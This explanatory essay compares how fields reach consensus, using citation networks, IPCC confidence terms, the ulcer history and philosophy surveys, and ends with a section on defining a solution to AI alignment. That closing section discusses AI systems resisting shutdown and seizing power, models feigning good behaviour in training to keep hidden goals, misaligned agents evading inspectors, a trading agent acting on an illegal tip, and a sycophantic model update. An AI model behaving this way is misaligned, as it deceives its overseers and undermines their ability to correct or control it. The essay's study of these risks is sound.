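The historian Naomi Oreskes measured consensus by reading 928 abstracts of published papers that a database listed under "global climate change". None rejected the view that people are warming the climate, and about a quarter took no position. In a larger review from 2013, John Cook and colleagues found that two thirds of nearly 12,000 abstracts took no position, and that 97% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. Papers that take no position are hard to interpret. A study of rainfall in Peru need not mention why the climate is warming, and scientists seldom restate what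 all their colleagues accept. Reviewers also have to use judgement to classify each abstract, which takes a lot of work and leaves room for bias.

### The structure of citations

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman wanted to measure consensus without relying on anyone's judgement of the papers. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), they started from Latour's idea that a settled fact becomes a "black box", which scientists use without looking inside. They reasoned that this change should be visible in citations.

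They began with a keyword search. For the question of whether sunlight causes cancer, for example, they looked for papers that mentioned the sun or ultraviolet radiation together with some term for cancer. They then built a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is a link. Each network covered only a limited number of years, and they moved this window forward to see how the network changed. For each window, a program divided the papers into groups so that as many citations as possible stayed within a group.

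Modularity measures how well such a division fits:

Q = (share of citations within groups) − (share expected if papers cited one another at random)

Suppose a field has two groups of equal size that give and receive equal numbers of citations. If citations were random, half would stay within a group. If 90% do, the modularity, Q, is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the field is sharply divided. If only 55% do, Q is 0.05, and the two groups hardly differ. Mark Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* notes that such methods can find that a network has no good division, which is also informative. Because modularity also depends on the size of the network, Shwed and Bearman adjusted it for the number of papers.

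During a dispute, each side builds mainly on its own results, so citations form separate clusters and modularity is high. Once the dispute ends, researchers on both sides cite the same core papers and move on to new questions. Modularity then falls, and Shwed and Bearman treated persistently low modularity as a sign of consensus.

The researchers tested the method on six questions that scientists had settled, according to Grantome's summary of the project, including whether smoking causes cancer (it does) and whether coffee does (it does not). In both cases, the divisions became less important as consensus formed. They then applied the method to whether vaccines cause autism and whether mobile phones cause cancer, which were both publicly contested at the time.

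Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, describe research on climate change as a spiral, in which answers quickly led to new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical and kept returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism followed a flat path, because scientists were answering outside critics and were not seriously divided themselves. The argument over mobile phones went on for years. WHO's cancer agency classed their radio waves as possibly carcinogenic in 2011, but a review that WHO commissioned concluded in 2024 that phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

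A fall in modularity cannot show what scientists agree on. Modularity fell similarly in research on smoking and on coffee, which reached opposite conclusions, so someone still has to read the papers. The sociologists adams and Light (2015) did so in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, after a US Supreme Court justice claimed that sociologists disagreed considerably about how the children of same-sex couples fare. In a network of 19,430 publications, modularity fell sharply from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s and then stayed low. The most cited recent papers agreed that these children did no worse than others. When adams and Light used only papers close to those cited in the court briefs, the pattern was the same but the consensus seemed to form later, so the estimated date of consensus depends partly on how the papers are selected.

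### What a citation means

Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark made the main criticism of Shwed and Bearman's method in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012). Shwed and Bearman treated a citation as a sign of agreement and a lack of citations as a sign of disagreement, but scientists also cite papers to attack them. If two hostile camps often criticise each other's papers, many citations cross between them and modularity is low. Anyone using the method would then mistake an open dispute for a consensus.

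Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of the groups, and that sorting citations into friendly and hostile would bring back the expert judgement they had set out to avoid. Hostile citations also seem to be rare. According to *Assessing the role of negative citations in science* (2015), at most about one in 50 citations in a leading immunology journal was critical. This reduces the problem, but the study also found that critical citations were concentrated on widely read papers, which matter most to the shape of the network.

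Modularity can also fall for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* analysed HIV research with a similar network, which links papers that share references, and found a sharp drop just after two journals began labelling their articles by discipline. Review articles can also have an effect, as McMahan and McFarland (2021) found in *Creative Destruction* that they substantially change the research communities they summarise. Citation analysis is therefore most useful for checking a claim that a field is divided or united, and is weak evidence on its own.

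### How the IPCC turns agreement into a statement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988, recruits scientists to assess published research and does none of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected officers choose among the nominees. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, who drew on more than 14,000 publications.

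The authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments. They must respond to every comment (the 2021 report received more than 78,000), and separate review editors check that they do. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line and must all accept it. The authors attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters.

The authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can put a probability on a finding, they use a fixed term for it. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. Because the terms are fixed, readers can follow a verdict from one report to the next.

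| Report | Human influence on the climate |
|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible influence |
| 2001 | Likely to have caused most of the recent warming |
| 2007 | Very likely to have caused most of it |
| 2013 | Extremely likely to be the dominant cause |
| 2021 | Unequivocal that people have warmed the climate |

According to Adams and Light, the citation network had settled well before the 2007 report. By contrast, the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came out before the citation network on that subject had settled. An official statement may therefore lag behind a consensus or help to create one.

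The IPCC's probabilities are mostly expert judgements with no long record to check them against, like the referees' 99% certainty about the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The procedure can also leave out whatever the authors cannot agree how to estimate. The 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but this range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because the authors thought the published research was insufficient to support a number. The report stated this exclusion, but a reader who missed it could have mistaken 59 cm for the worst case.

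Stating low agreement openly is better than hiding it. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes a consensus report on radiation that leading geneticists wrote for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1956. The geneticists disagreed seriously about safe doses but hid their disagreement, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and partly because they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

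### When agreement is evidence of truth

Condorcet's jury theorem explains why agreement can be strong evidence. If 101 experts judge a question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all copied one textbook, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the textbook alone. And if each expert has only a 40% chance of being right, because the available evidence is misleading, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. An outsider who sees 101 experts agree usually can't tell which case applies.

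Miller answers by asking what best explains the agreement. It may be shared knowledge, luck, a common bias, or a decision to present a united front. He argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold, each of which is a matter of degree.

The experts must share standards, so that they mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. Delegations at a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo agreed on a document that endorsed "reproductive rights", but they understood the phrase differently, so their agreement was superficial. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics, which Miller thinks is enough for a real consensus on the theory's predictions.

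The evidence must also be varied. A claim that rests on laboratory experiments, animal studies and hospital records is unlikely to be wrong because of a fault in one method.

Miller's third condition is social diversity. Suppose scientists agreed, on varied evidence, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies had paid for all of that evidence. Miller would not trust the agreement unless publicly funded researchers shared it. Jacob Stegenga objects that strict methods of assessing evidence can control bias without social diversity, and that too much diversity can make it harder to agree on an assessment. He may be right about what experts need. But people outside a field, who usually cannot judge its methods, can still find out who paid for the studies.

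### The 95% threshold

The philosopher Peter Vickers argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that we can treat a scientific claim as established for good if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a plain fact, provided their community is large, international and diverse in perspective.

The 95% threshold is arbitrary, since nothing important changes between 94% and 96%. Five sigma is arbitrary too, and physicists still benefit from having a threshold before anyone announces a discovery. A bigger problem is that the percentage depends on who is in the sample. Doran and Zimmerman's survey passes Vickers's test at 97% or fails it at 82%, depending on which scientists count as "relevant". Anyone who wanted to use the test in a law, for instance to make AI development wait for scientific consensus, would first have to settle who counts, and each side would know which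 definition favoured it.

A 95% threshold leaves room for a few dissenters. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén asks whether complete agreement would carry more weight. Sometimes it should carry less, because people may have been forced to agree. Soviet biologists publicly agreed with Trofim Lysenko's theory of how organisms adapt because those who did not risked the Gulag. If a few critics publish freely and still persuade almost nobody, outsiders have some reason to think that the others agreed voluntarily.

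### Communities that settle too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models to study how honest scientists could agree on the wrong answer. In his basic model, each scientist chooses between an established treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is slightly better. In each round, the scientists use whichever treatment they think is better, share the results with certain colleagues, and revise their opinions.

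Scientists who give up on the new treatment stop producing evidence about it, so if a run of bad luck makes everyone give up, nobody will discover the mistake. One misleading run can discourage the whole community when all the scientists see every result. If each hears from only two others, some are likely to keep testing the treatment long enough for later results to outweigh the misleading ones. This explains why Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

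In 2010 he added that stubborn scientists can have the same benefit, because they keep testing an unpopular idea. But if scientists are stubborn and communicate little, the community can stay divided indefinitely. Cocchiaro and Trpin, in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement*, draw a similar distinction for real disputes. Two friends who disagree about a car they glimpsed should both become less sure, but two research teams that can still gather evidence may do better to keep their views for a while.

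Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor re-examined Zollman's result in 2017 with a wider range of settings. Poor communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small experiments and two treatments of nearly equal quality. With more data per round, bad luck rarely misled anyone, and faster communication helped the community reach the right answer sooner. The models show that sharing results can do harm, but they give little reason to think that it usually does. They also leave out a good deal, including scientists with fixed biases. Miller cites work by Bruner and Bennett Holman, who added such agents and found that a community could then settle on a falsehood or never agree.

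### Peptic ulcers

For much of the twentieth century, doctors thought that too much stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum just below it. Many blamed stress or diet for the acid. Drugs and operations that reduced acid healed most ulcers, which was good evidence that acid played a part. But the ulcers usually returned when patients stopped the drugs, so many people took them for years. Doctors also thought that bacteria could not live in the stomach. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding none in samples from more than 1,000 patients, probably because his stain showed them poorly.

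Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, began to notice curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979. In 1982 he and Barry Marshall, a young physician, examined 100 patients. They found the bacteria in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers and in most of those who had stomach ulcers. They also grew the organism, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, after some culture plates had stayed in the incubator over the Easter weekend.

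The following year the Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected Marshall's abstract for its annual meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 it received. The *Lancet* published the full study in 1984. That year Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer.

Critics objected that the bacteria might have colonised tissue that was already damaged, and that many people carried them without ever having an ulcer. The best way to answer them was to remove the bacteria and see whether the ulcers came back. In a trial that Marshall and his colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 21% of the patients whose infection had cleared and in 84% of those still infected. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting antibiotics, the corresponding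 rates were 8% and 86%.

In February 1994 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with *Helicobacter pylori*. Miriam Solomon, a philosopher who has studied the NIH panels, argues that such panels are premature when the evidence is insufficient and redundant when it is clear. The ulcer panel met a year after the Austrian trial of antibiotics and added no new evidence. But practising doctors still needed to hear the result. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, only about 5% of American ulcer patients were receiving antibiotics in 1995.

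The physician Kimball Atwood argued in 2004 that the popular story of a profession stubbornly resisting the bacterial explanation of ulcers is largely a myth, and that researchers took the idea seriously from early on, tested it, and accepted it about as fast as the evidence allowed. His argument is convincing for the years up to 1988, because Marshall and Warren had by then shown that the bacteria and the ulcers occurred together but not that one caused the other. It is a much weaker defence of the doctors who were still prescribing only acid-reducing drugs in 1995.

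It also does not explain why the acid theory had seemed so secure. The theory did fairly well on Miller's first two conditions, since doctors shared standards and had evidence from drugs, surgery and physiology. But varied evidence supports a theory against a rival only if the rival predicts something different, and an infection that makes the stomach lining vulnerable to acid would lead to the same results in all three areas.

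Zollman's historical example of a community that settled too soon was ulcer research. He suggested that Palmer's study had spread quickly and discouraged others from looking for bacteria. In 2021 Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann analysed papers on ulcers from the decade before the study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory, so Palmer's mistake cannot have been the main reason they gave it up.

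## Why fields differ

Mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, while the World Health Organization waited more than two years after the last natural case of smallpox before declaring the disease eradicated. The table compares these and the other cases by field.

| Field | What people check | Who checks | Usual time to recognition | Cost of a false acceptance | How people reverse a verdict |
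|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether each step follows and the proof establishes the stated theorem | Referees, other specialists, proof assistants | Years for a long written proof, days for a formal one | Later theorems lose their support | Someone finds a gap or a counterexample |
| Particle physics | Whether chance or a known error could explain a signal | The team, then a second experiment | Months to about two years | Wasted research | A repeat fails, or someone finds the fault |
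| Structural biology | Predicted shapes against unpublished measurements | Independent assessors | A few months per contest | Misdirected experiments | New measurements contradict the predictions |
| Cryptography | Whether any known attack works | Rival designers, outside researchers | Three to eight years | Exposed secrets, including old messages | Someone publishes an attack and users replace the scheme |
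| Aviation | Whether an aircraft meets safety rules | The authority and authorised company staff | Several years | Deaths | The authority grounds the aircraft |
| Public health (ending a disease) | Whether active searches still find local spread | Commissions of outside experts | One to three years after the last case | Undetected outbreaks | The health authority withdraws the status |

The recognition times are approximate, and most are counted from when someone presents a finished candidate solution. CASP's organisers held contests for 26 years before predictions were good enough, then took only months to announce that they were.

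### Five variables

Fields differ in how precisely they state their problems. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line of Lean, and that line was added to the library without a proof. Alignment researchers have no comparable statement of their problem. The Longitude Act set a limit in miles but also required a "practicable" method, and Harrison and the Commissioners argued for years about what he still had to show. Even a precise criterion can be impossible to test directly, as with the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

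Fields differ in how long it takes to check a solution compared with finding one. The Riemann proof took weeks to find and minutes to check. A company can write flight software in a few years but could never run it long enough to demonstrate that it meets its reliability target.

The effort needed to check a result can also change within a field. The mathematician Floris van Doorn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks, even when the computer already has all the definitions. Few mathematicians thought this worth the effort, but AI has since removed much of the work. Rules can lag behind such a change, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait does.

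Cryptographers can easily check that an attack breaks a scheme, but they have no easy way to confirm that a scheme is secure. HAWK's designers could therefore give it up within a day, although years of review had not been enough to show that it was safe.

If people can't easily check a solution beforehand, its faults may still show up in use. People notice an air crash within hours, even if they take months to find the cause. But a cipher may be broken without its users noticing, because whoever is reading the messages keeps quiet. The error in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem also caused no practical problems, because the theorem was true.

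Fields also differ in whether people have a reason to look for faults in a claimed solution. Cryptographers build reputations by breaking one another's schemes. But the people who know a new airliner best work for the company trying to sell it, and psychologists before the 2010s gained little by repeating a colleague's experiment.

Finally, it matters whether people can undo an error, because this affects how sure they need to be beforehand. Suppose that accepting a correct solution brings a benefit B and accepting a wrong one does damage C. If p is the probability that the solution is correct, accepting it is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

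p > C / (B + C)

If accepting a wrong solution would do as much damage as accepting a correct one would do good, a community needs only a better than even chance that the solution is correct. If the damage would be 99 times as large as the benefit, that chance must be above 99%. Being able to withdraw a solution quickly reduces the damage. Retracting a physics paper can limit the harm from an error, but withdrawing a flawed encryption scheme doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already copied.

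Mathematicians demand more certainty than anybody else, even though a false theorem seldom hurts anyone. Part of the reason is that theorems depend on one another, so small doubts add up across a chain of results as they do across the steps of a long proof. Mathematicians can also reach near-certainty fairly easily, whereas an aviation authority that insisted on it would never certify an aircraft.

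### Research that compares fields

Five variables can be made to fit almost any differences among six fields, so the explanation needs testing on more fields. In 1984 the sociologist Richard Whitley proposed two broader variables, task uncertainty and mutual dependence. Task uncertainty is high when researchers disagree about which problems matter or can't easily tell what a result means. Mutual dependence is high when they need one another's results and methods, or have to convince the same colleagues that their work is important.

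Whitley describes physics as having low uncertainty and high dependence. Physicists who share an accelerator have to agree on what to look for and what would count as finding it. Management research is close to the opposite, because two groups can study different questions by different methods for decades without having to settle which is right.

Whitley relied on historical and sociological studies rather than measurements. Later researchers turned his variables into indicators and applied them to 436,074 publications from six years between 1990 and 2010. They found that mature fields had more stable topics and intellectual leaders. They also found that the components of each variable could differ greatly within one field, so a single score for "task uncertainty" may be misleading.

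Task uncertainty overlaps with imprecise problems and expensive checks. Mutual dependence covers whether researchers need to agree at all, which the five variables leave out. But institutions are unlikely to explain all the differences between fields. In *Scientific Communication and Cognitive Codification*, Leydesdorff (2009) argues that a field's intellectual content has to count as an independent source of variation.

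*The Hierarchy of the sciences?* (Cole, 1983) provides the strongest evidence against a simple ranking of fields. It draws together seven years of studies comparing the natural and social sciences. Stephen Cole found about as much disagreement in physics as in sociology over which colleagues had done good work and which proposals deserved money. In one experiment, he and his colleagues had a second set of reviewers assess 150 proposals that had been submitted to the US National Science Foundation. In both solid-state physics and economics, funding depended heavily on which reviewers happened to read a proposal.

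Cole distinguished this research frontier from the core, the established results that students learn from textbooks. The core did differ between fields, as textbooks in the natural sciences changed less over time and those in the social sciences relied more on recent work.

Cole's findings are compatible with the five variables. A grant reviewer has to guess whether unfinished work will succeed, and easy checks on finished work don't help much with that guess. They should instead help a field move results from the frontier to the core. Critics have also suggested that Cole missed a pattern by looking at his measures one at a time. McFarland and colleagues compared the language of published papers in eight disciplines and found consistent differences in consensus between the natural and social sciences, though some disciplines were out of the expected order.

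Daniele Fanelli looked for differences between fields at the research frontier. He reasoned that researchers should have to report failed hypotheses more often in fields where the data leave little room for interpretation. For *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2010), he searched 10,837 journals for papers in which researchers said they had tested a hypothesis, and classified 2,434 of these papers from 20 disciplines.

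Of the papers Fanelli examined, 84% reported full or partial support for the hypothesis. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science (odds of about 2.4 to 1) to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry (about 10.8 to 1). After adjusting for papers that tested several hypotheses, Fanelli put the odds in psychology and psychiatry at about five times those in space science. Noisy data can't explain the difference, since noise makes a true hypothesis harder to confirm and the physical sciences usually have less of it.

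The pattern was weak, however. Physics and chemistry reported more positive results than the general social sciences, and applied disciplines had high rates of positive results whatever they studied. Differences between disciplines accounted for only about 5% of the variation among papers. Fanelli also knew each paper's discipline when he classified it, so his expectations may have influenced his classifications. A high rate of positive results may also just mean that researchers tested ideas they already had good reason to believe.

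In a later study, Fanelli found that the share of positive results across fields rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007, according to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*. The rise was steeper in the social sciences than in the physical sciences. Human behaviour is very unlikely to have become that much more complex in 17 years, so much of the change probably came from what journals and employers rewarded.

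Definitions of "hard" science all seem to converge on consensus, as Fanelli and Glänzel (2013) observe in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, so it would be circular to say that physicists agree because physics is a hard science. The philosopher Auguste Comte offered a better explanation in the nineteenth century, the complexity of what a field studies. But mathematics fits this explanation awkwardly, because modern mathematics is complex and mathematicians still agree. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* treats it as a partial exception. A better explanation for agreement among mathematicians is that checking a proof takes less work than finding one.

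None of these studies measured whether errors can be undone, so the case for that variable rests on the examples alone.

### Philosophy

Philosophy seems to have almost no settled results. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen writes that its cutting edge "is pretty much the whole of it". He concedes that physicists disagree deeply about the newest particle theories, but points out that they also have a large body of settled results.

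In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged much less on the truth about their big questions, such as whether we have free will, than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. He counts the questions that were big at the start of a period, because people tend to stop calling a question big once they agree on the answer.

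His main evidence is the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, which put 30 questions to philosophers at 99 leading departments. About 47% of them replied. Only one view, that the external world exists and we can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, the most popular answer had less than 60%. For instance, 57% accepted or leaned towards physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and the three main theories of ethics got 26%, 24% and 18%.

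The organisers repeated the survey in 2020, which makes it possible to check whether philosophers' opinions are converging. At comparable departments, no view gained or lost more than 7.5 percentage points relative to its rivals. Among philosophers who answered both times, most changes were under two points. However, eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and only 27% of those invited at the comparable departments completed the second survey.

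Chalmers also compares mathematics and philosophy over a longer period. Of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900, he counted about ten as clearly solved and seven as partly solved. By contrast, none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* has an answer that everyone accepts.

Chalmers's explanation is that a philosopher can usually reject a premise without giving up much. One argument that consciousness is not physical has two premises: we can conceive of a "zombie", a creature physically identical to a person but with no experiences, and whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible. If zombies are possible, consciousness must be something over and above the physical facts. In the 2009 survey, 16% denied that zombies are conceivable, 36% said that they are conceivable but not possible, and 23% accepted that they are possible.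 A physicalist can take either of the first two positions and keep both the theory and the respect of colleagues. A physicist who rejected a well-replicated measurement would find that much harder.

Philosophers are better at ruling answers out. Chalmers's example is Edmund Gettier's argument that knowledge is more than justified true belief. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock may have a justified true belief without knowing the time. But philosophers agree on this less than Chalmers suggests. In a 2020 survey, about 23% of those assigned the question still accepted or leaned towards the definition Gettier attacked.

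The most popular explanation for why philosophy seems to solve fewer problems than physics is that its solved questions become part of other fields. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy and became separate fields as their practitioners found more decisive methods. Philosophers are left with the questions nobody yet knows how to settle, so they compare badly with physicists.

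Chalmers thinks this reply is partly right, but he points out that psychologists took over much of the study of the mind without settling how it relates to the body. The reply also doesn't explain why only some questions acquired a decisive method, which he leaves open. More work has not been enough so far. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) still finds no convergence on the big questions, despite long-term growth in what professional philosophers publish.

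Dellsén, Lawler and Norton offer a different defence in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, arguing that philosophers may have made progress without being able to tell. Somebody may have answered the question of free will correctly long ago. If so, philosophers have falsely rejected that answer ever since, and it is hard to see how they would find out.

Rewarding people for refuting claims does little to end a dispute unless others can easily check the refutation. A good objection can make a career in philosophy, much as a good attack can in cryptography. A cryptographer who breaks a cipher can produce the decrypted message, but a philosopher has to persuade people that the objection works, and they can reject its premises too.

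## What would count as solving AI alignment

People who work on AI alignment disagree about what a solution would be. Some would settle for a superintelligent AI that does useful work without seizing power. Others want a method that would work for every AI system anyone could build, and a few doubt that alignment is the sort of problem people can solve. Researchers who accept the same experimental results may therefore disagree about whether the problem is solved.

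### Carlsmith's four conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), says that people have solved the problem if they meet four conditions:

- Safety: they have avoided a "loss of control", in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. An AI has gone rogue if it seeks power, for example by resisting shutdown, when neither its user nor its designer intended this.
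- Benefits: they have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which might include cures for diseases.
- Creation: they have built superintelligent AI agents, which are far better than any human expert at almost every mental task.
- Elicitation: they have become able to draw on these agents' main beneficial capabilities safely.

He also names the other possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Did people avoid losing control? | Did they build superintelligent agents? | Can they safely use the agents' main capabilities? | Do they have access to the main benefits? |
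|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | No | Either | Either | Either |
| Avoided | Yes | No | Not applicable | Perhaps, by other means |
| Handled | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps, by other means |
| Solved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People would have "handled" the problem if, for instance, they could trust their superintelligent agents only with mathematics. They might still get most of the benefits from less capable AIs.

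Carlsmith deliberately leaves out several stricter standards. By his definition, a solution doesn't have to work for the most powerful AI physically possible, keep up with reckless competitors, or last. The AI also doesn't have to share all the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. One company could therefore solve the problem while another company's rogue AI was about to take over. He accepts this because the first company would at least have superintelligent help with whatever came next.

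A reader of an earlier version thought the definition too broad. If a superintelligent AI tried to help its users, but people missed the benefits through misuse or poor coordination, it seemed wrong to the reader to say that they had failed to solve alignment. Carlsmith replied that his definition requires only access to the benefits. Under it, people who could use AI to end disease have solved the problem even if they choose not to do so.

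The reader also objected that a company could meet the definition by restricting its AIs so tightly that they never had a chance to rebel. He wanted a solution to work without controls much harsher than the ones people accept for one another. Carlsmith pointed out that we also rely on both motives and restrictions with humans, as a bank does when it hires honest cashiers and still counts the money. But he agreed that it is odd to call the problem "solved" if the AIs would kill their users at the first good opportunity. He wondered whether to speak instead of solving the problem of existential risk from power-seeking AI.

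That concession limits how long a verdict could last, because a company that relied on restrictions would have to recheck them whenever its AIs became more capable. The definition is also limited as a test, because nobody can meet it before building a superintelligence. An aviation authority certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers, and a government that wanted similar assurance about a superintelligence would need a different criterion.

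### Leike's two paths

Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, described two ways to keep all future AI systems aligned in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (Leike, 2022). In the first, alignment research stays ahead of AI capabilities, and researchers use each generation of AI to help align the next. In the second, researchers find a solution that scales indefinitely, which everyone then only has to adopt. He did not know whether either was possible, but thought the second would need four parts.

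One possible solution is a formal theory that defines exactly what it means for a system to be aligned with a person. It would have to cover tasks the person can't understand, preferences that contradict one another, and cases with many people and many AIs. Researchers would also have to agree that it defined the right problem. Jan Leike had no idea how to approach this, and his estimates of its difficulty varied by many orders of magnitude.

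The second is a fair process for finding out what people value. Leike wanted it to include all of humanity, be run outside any technology company, and allow values to change. An AI might be able to predict the outcome without consulting anybody, but he expected most people to reject that as illegitimate.

The third part is a set of training techniques that produce fully aligned systems. Researchers were already working on training techniques, but they only wanted a system safe enough to help with further research. He wrote that "we don't even know what exactly it means" for a system to be fully aligned.

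The fourth is a way to prove that a particular AI system meets the definition. For a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the theorem alone would take at least 175 gigabytes. At the time, the best methods could prove only that small image classifiers resist tiny changes to a picture.

If all four parts existed, a computer could check a proof of alignment as it checks other formal proofs. But while the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, this theorem would have to include a description of human values. That description might itself be a neural network with errors, in which case a valid proof could establish the wrong theorem.

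The first path avoids these difficulties, but researchers would have to decide again for each generation of AI systems whether their methods had worked. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicted that this approach would probably leave people unsure whether they had solved alignment for more capable systems, and that they would then have to either risk deploying a superhuman AI or block it.

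By 2026 Leike had adopted a more modest goal for his field. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he writes that humans need only build an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That AI could then work out how to align a superintelligence. He expects humans to be able to check a human-level AI researcher because humans are experts in the same subject.

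A reader of Leike's post objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model did most of the research, they would share its errors of judgement and might not catch them in each other's work, just as two referees who learned the same false lemma could both accept a proof that uses it. Leike's goal is easier to reach than a general solution, but people would still need an independent way to check the AI's conclusions.

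### Is "solving alignment" a category mistake?

The essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* (2025) argues that nobody solves alignment, just as nobody solves marriage or international relations. Couples and governments keep adjusting as they and their circumstances change. AI systems and the people who use them will change too, so one fixed solution could not fit them for long.

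The essay also covers the question of whose wishes an AI should follow. Users, shareholders, voters and developers want different things. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that flattered people too much, even though many users rated it highly.

Some readers replied that a system that competently managed the changes would be a solution. This seems right for changing goals. A ship's autopilot can follow a new heading without being redesigned, and an AI that accepted correction could similarly follow new instructions. Leike's indefinite solution also allows for changing values. But somebody still has to choose the instructions. Carlsmith leaves that question out of his definition, so under it an AI general that invades a country on a dictator's orders has not gone rogue. Leike includes the question, and could say that alignment is still unsolved in the same world.

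Aviation safety is a better test of the category-mistake objection than marriage, because people manage it continuously and still reach definite verdicts. Regulators certify each new aircraft design, and they can withdraw the certificate later. People could also decide whether a particular AI system is aligned well enough for a particular use, even if they had to review that decision every year. The objection is therefore a good argument against a permanent verdict, but it gives little reason to reject a temporary one.

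However, alignment may be harder to manage than aviation. A crack in a wing usually grows and becomes easier to find, but a misaligned AI may escape correction because inspectors can't detect it. A post on Redwood Research's blog, co-written by Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal, argues that these undetected misaligned AIs would accumulate. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, ten of them drift out of alignment each month, and inspectors find and correct nine. After two years, about 24 misaligned agents would be at work, but the inspectors might think nothing had changed because they had found nine every month.

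### How close is a solution?

Around the end of 2025, three researchers published assessments with seemingly contradictory titles. Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), and Leike wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable.

All three thought current models behaved fairly well. Garriga-Alonso discussed an experiment where an AI trading agent acted on an illegal tip. Clear instructions against such trades cut the misbehaviour to almost nothing, so he thought the agent had guessed what its managers wanted. Leike reported that Anthropic's models had improved greatly between May and November 2025 in tests where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned".

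Some of the dispute over whether alignment is solved is about which systems the word "solved" covers. Garriga-Alonso describes alignment as "basically solved" for current models, but he also lists a remaining risk from future ones. Leike and Hubinger use the word for superintelligence. Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce. He and Hubinger could both agree that current models are mostly aligned and that nobody has a proven method for much more capable ones, without changing their minds about any experiment.

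Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger disagree about what the present evidence implies for later systems. Garriga-Alonso expects that the tools people have now "will probably suffice", while Hubinger thinks the hardest problems have hardly appeared yet. Hubinger worries most about training AIs on long tasks, such as running a company, because this would reward them for gathering money and influence. An AI that acquired its own long-term goals might then behave well during training so that nobody would change those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25%. He has since lowered a separate estimate, the chance that training a model to predict text would make it misaligned, from 5–10% to 1–5%, because larger models have not shown this problem.

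In the comments on Hubinger's post, Garriga-Alonso argued that an aligned model could supervise a slightly smarter one, which could supervise the next. Hubinger replied that the gap between models keeps growing, because capabilities improve exponentially. Another commenter pointed out that whether the gap grows depends on the unit. If the longest task a model can do goes from one hour to two, four and eight, the gap grows in hours but stays the same in doublings. Neither unit measures whether one model can supervise the next, so that has to be tested by experiment.

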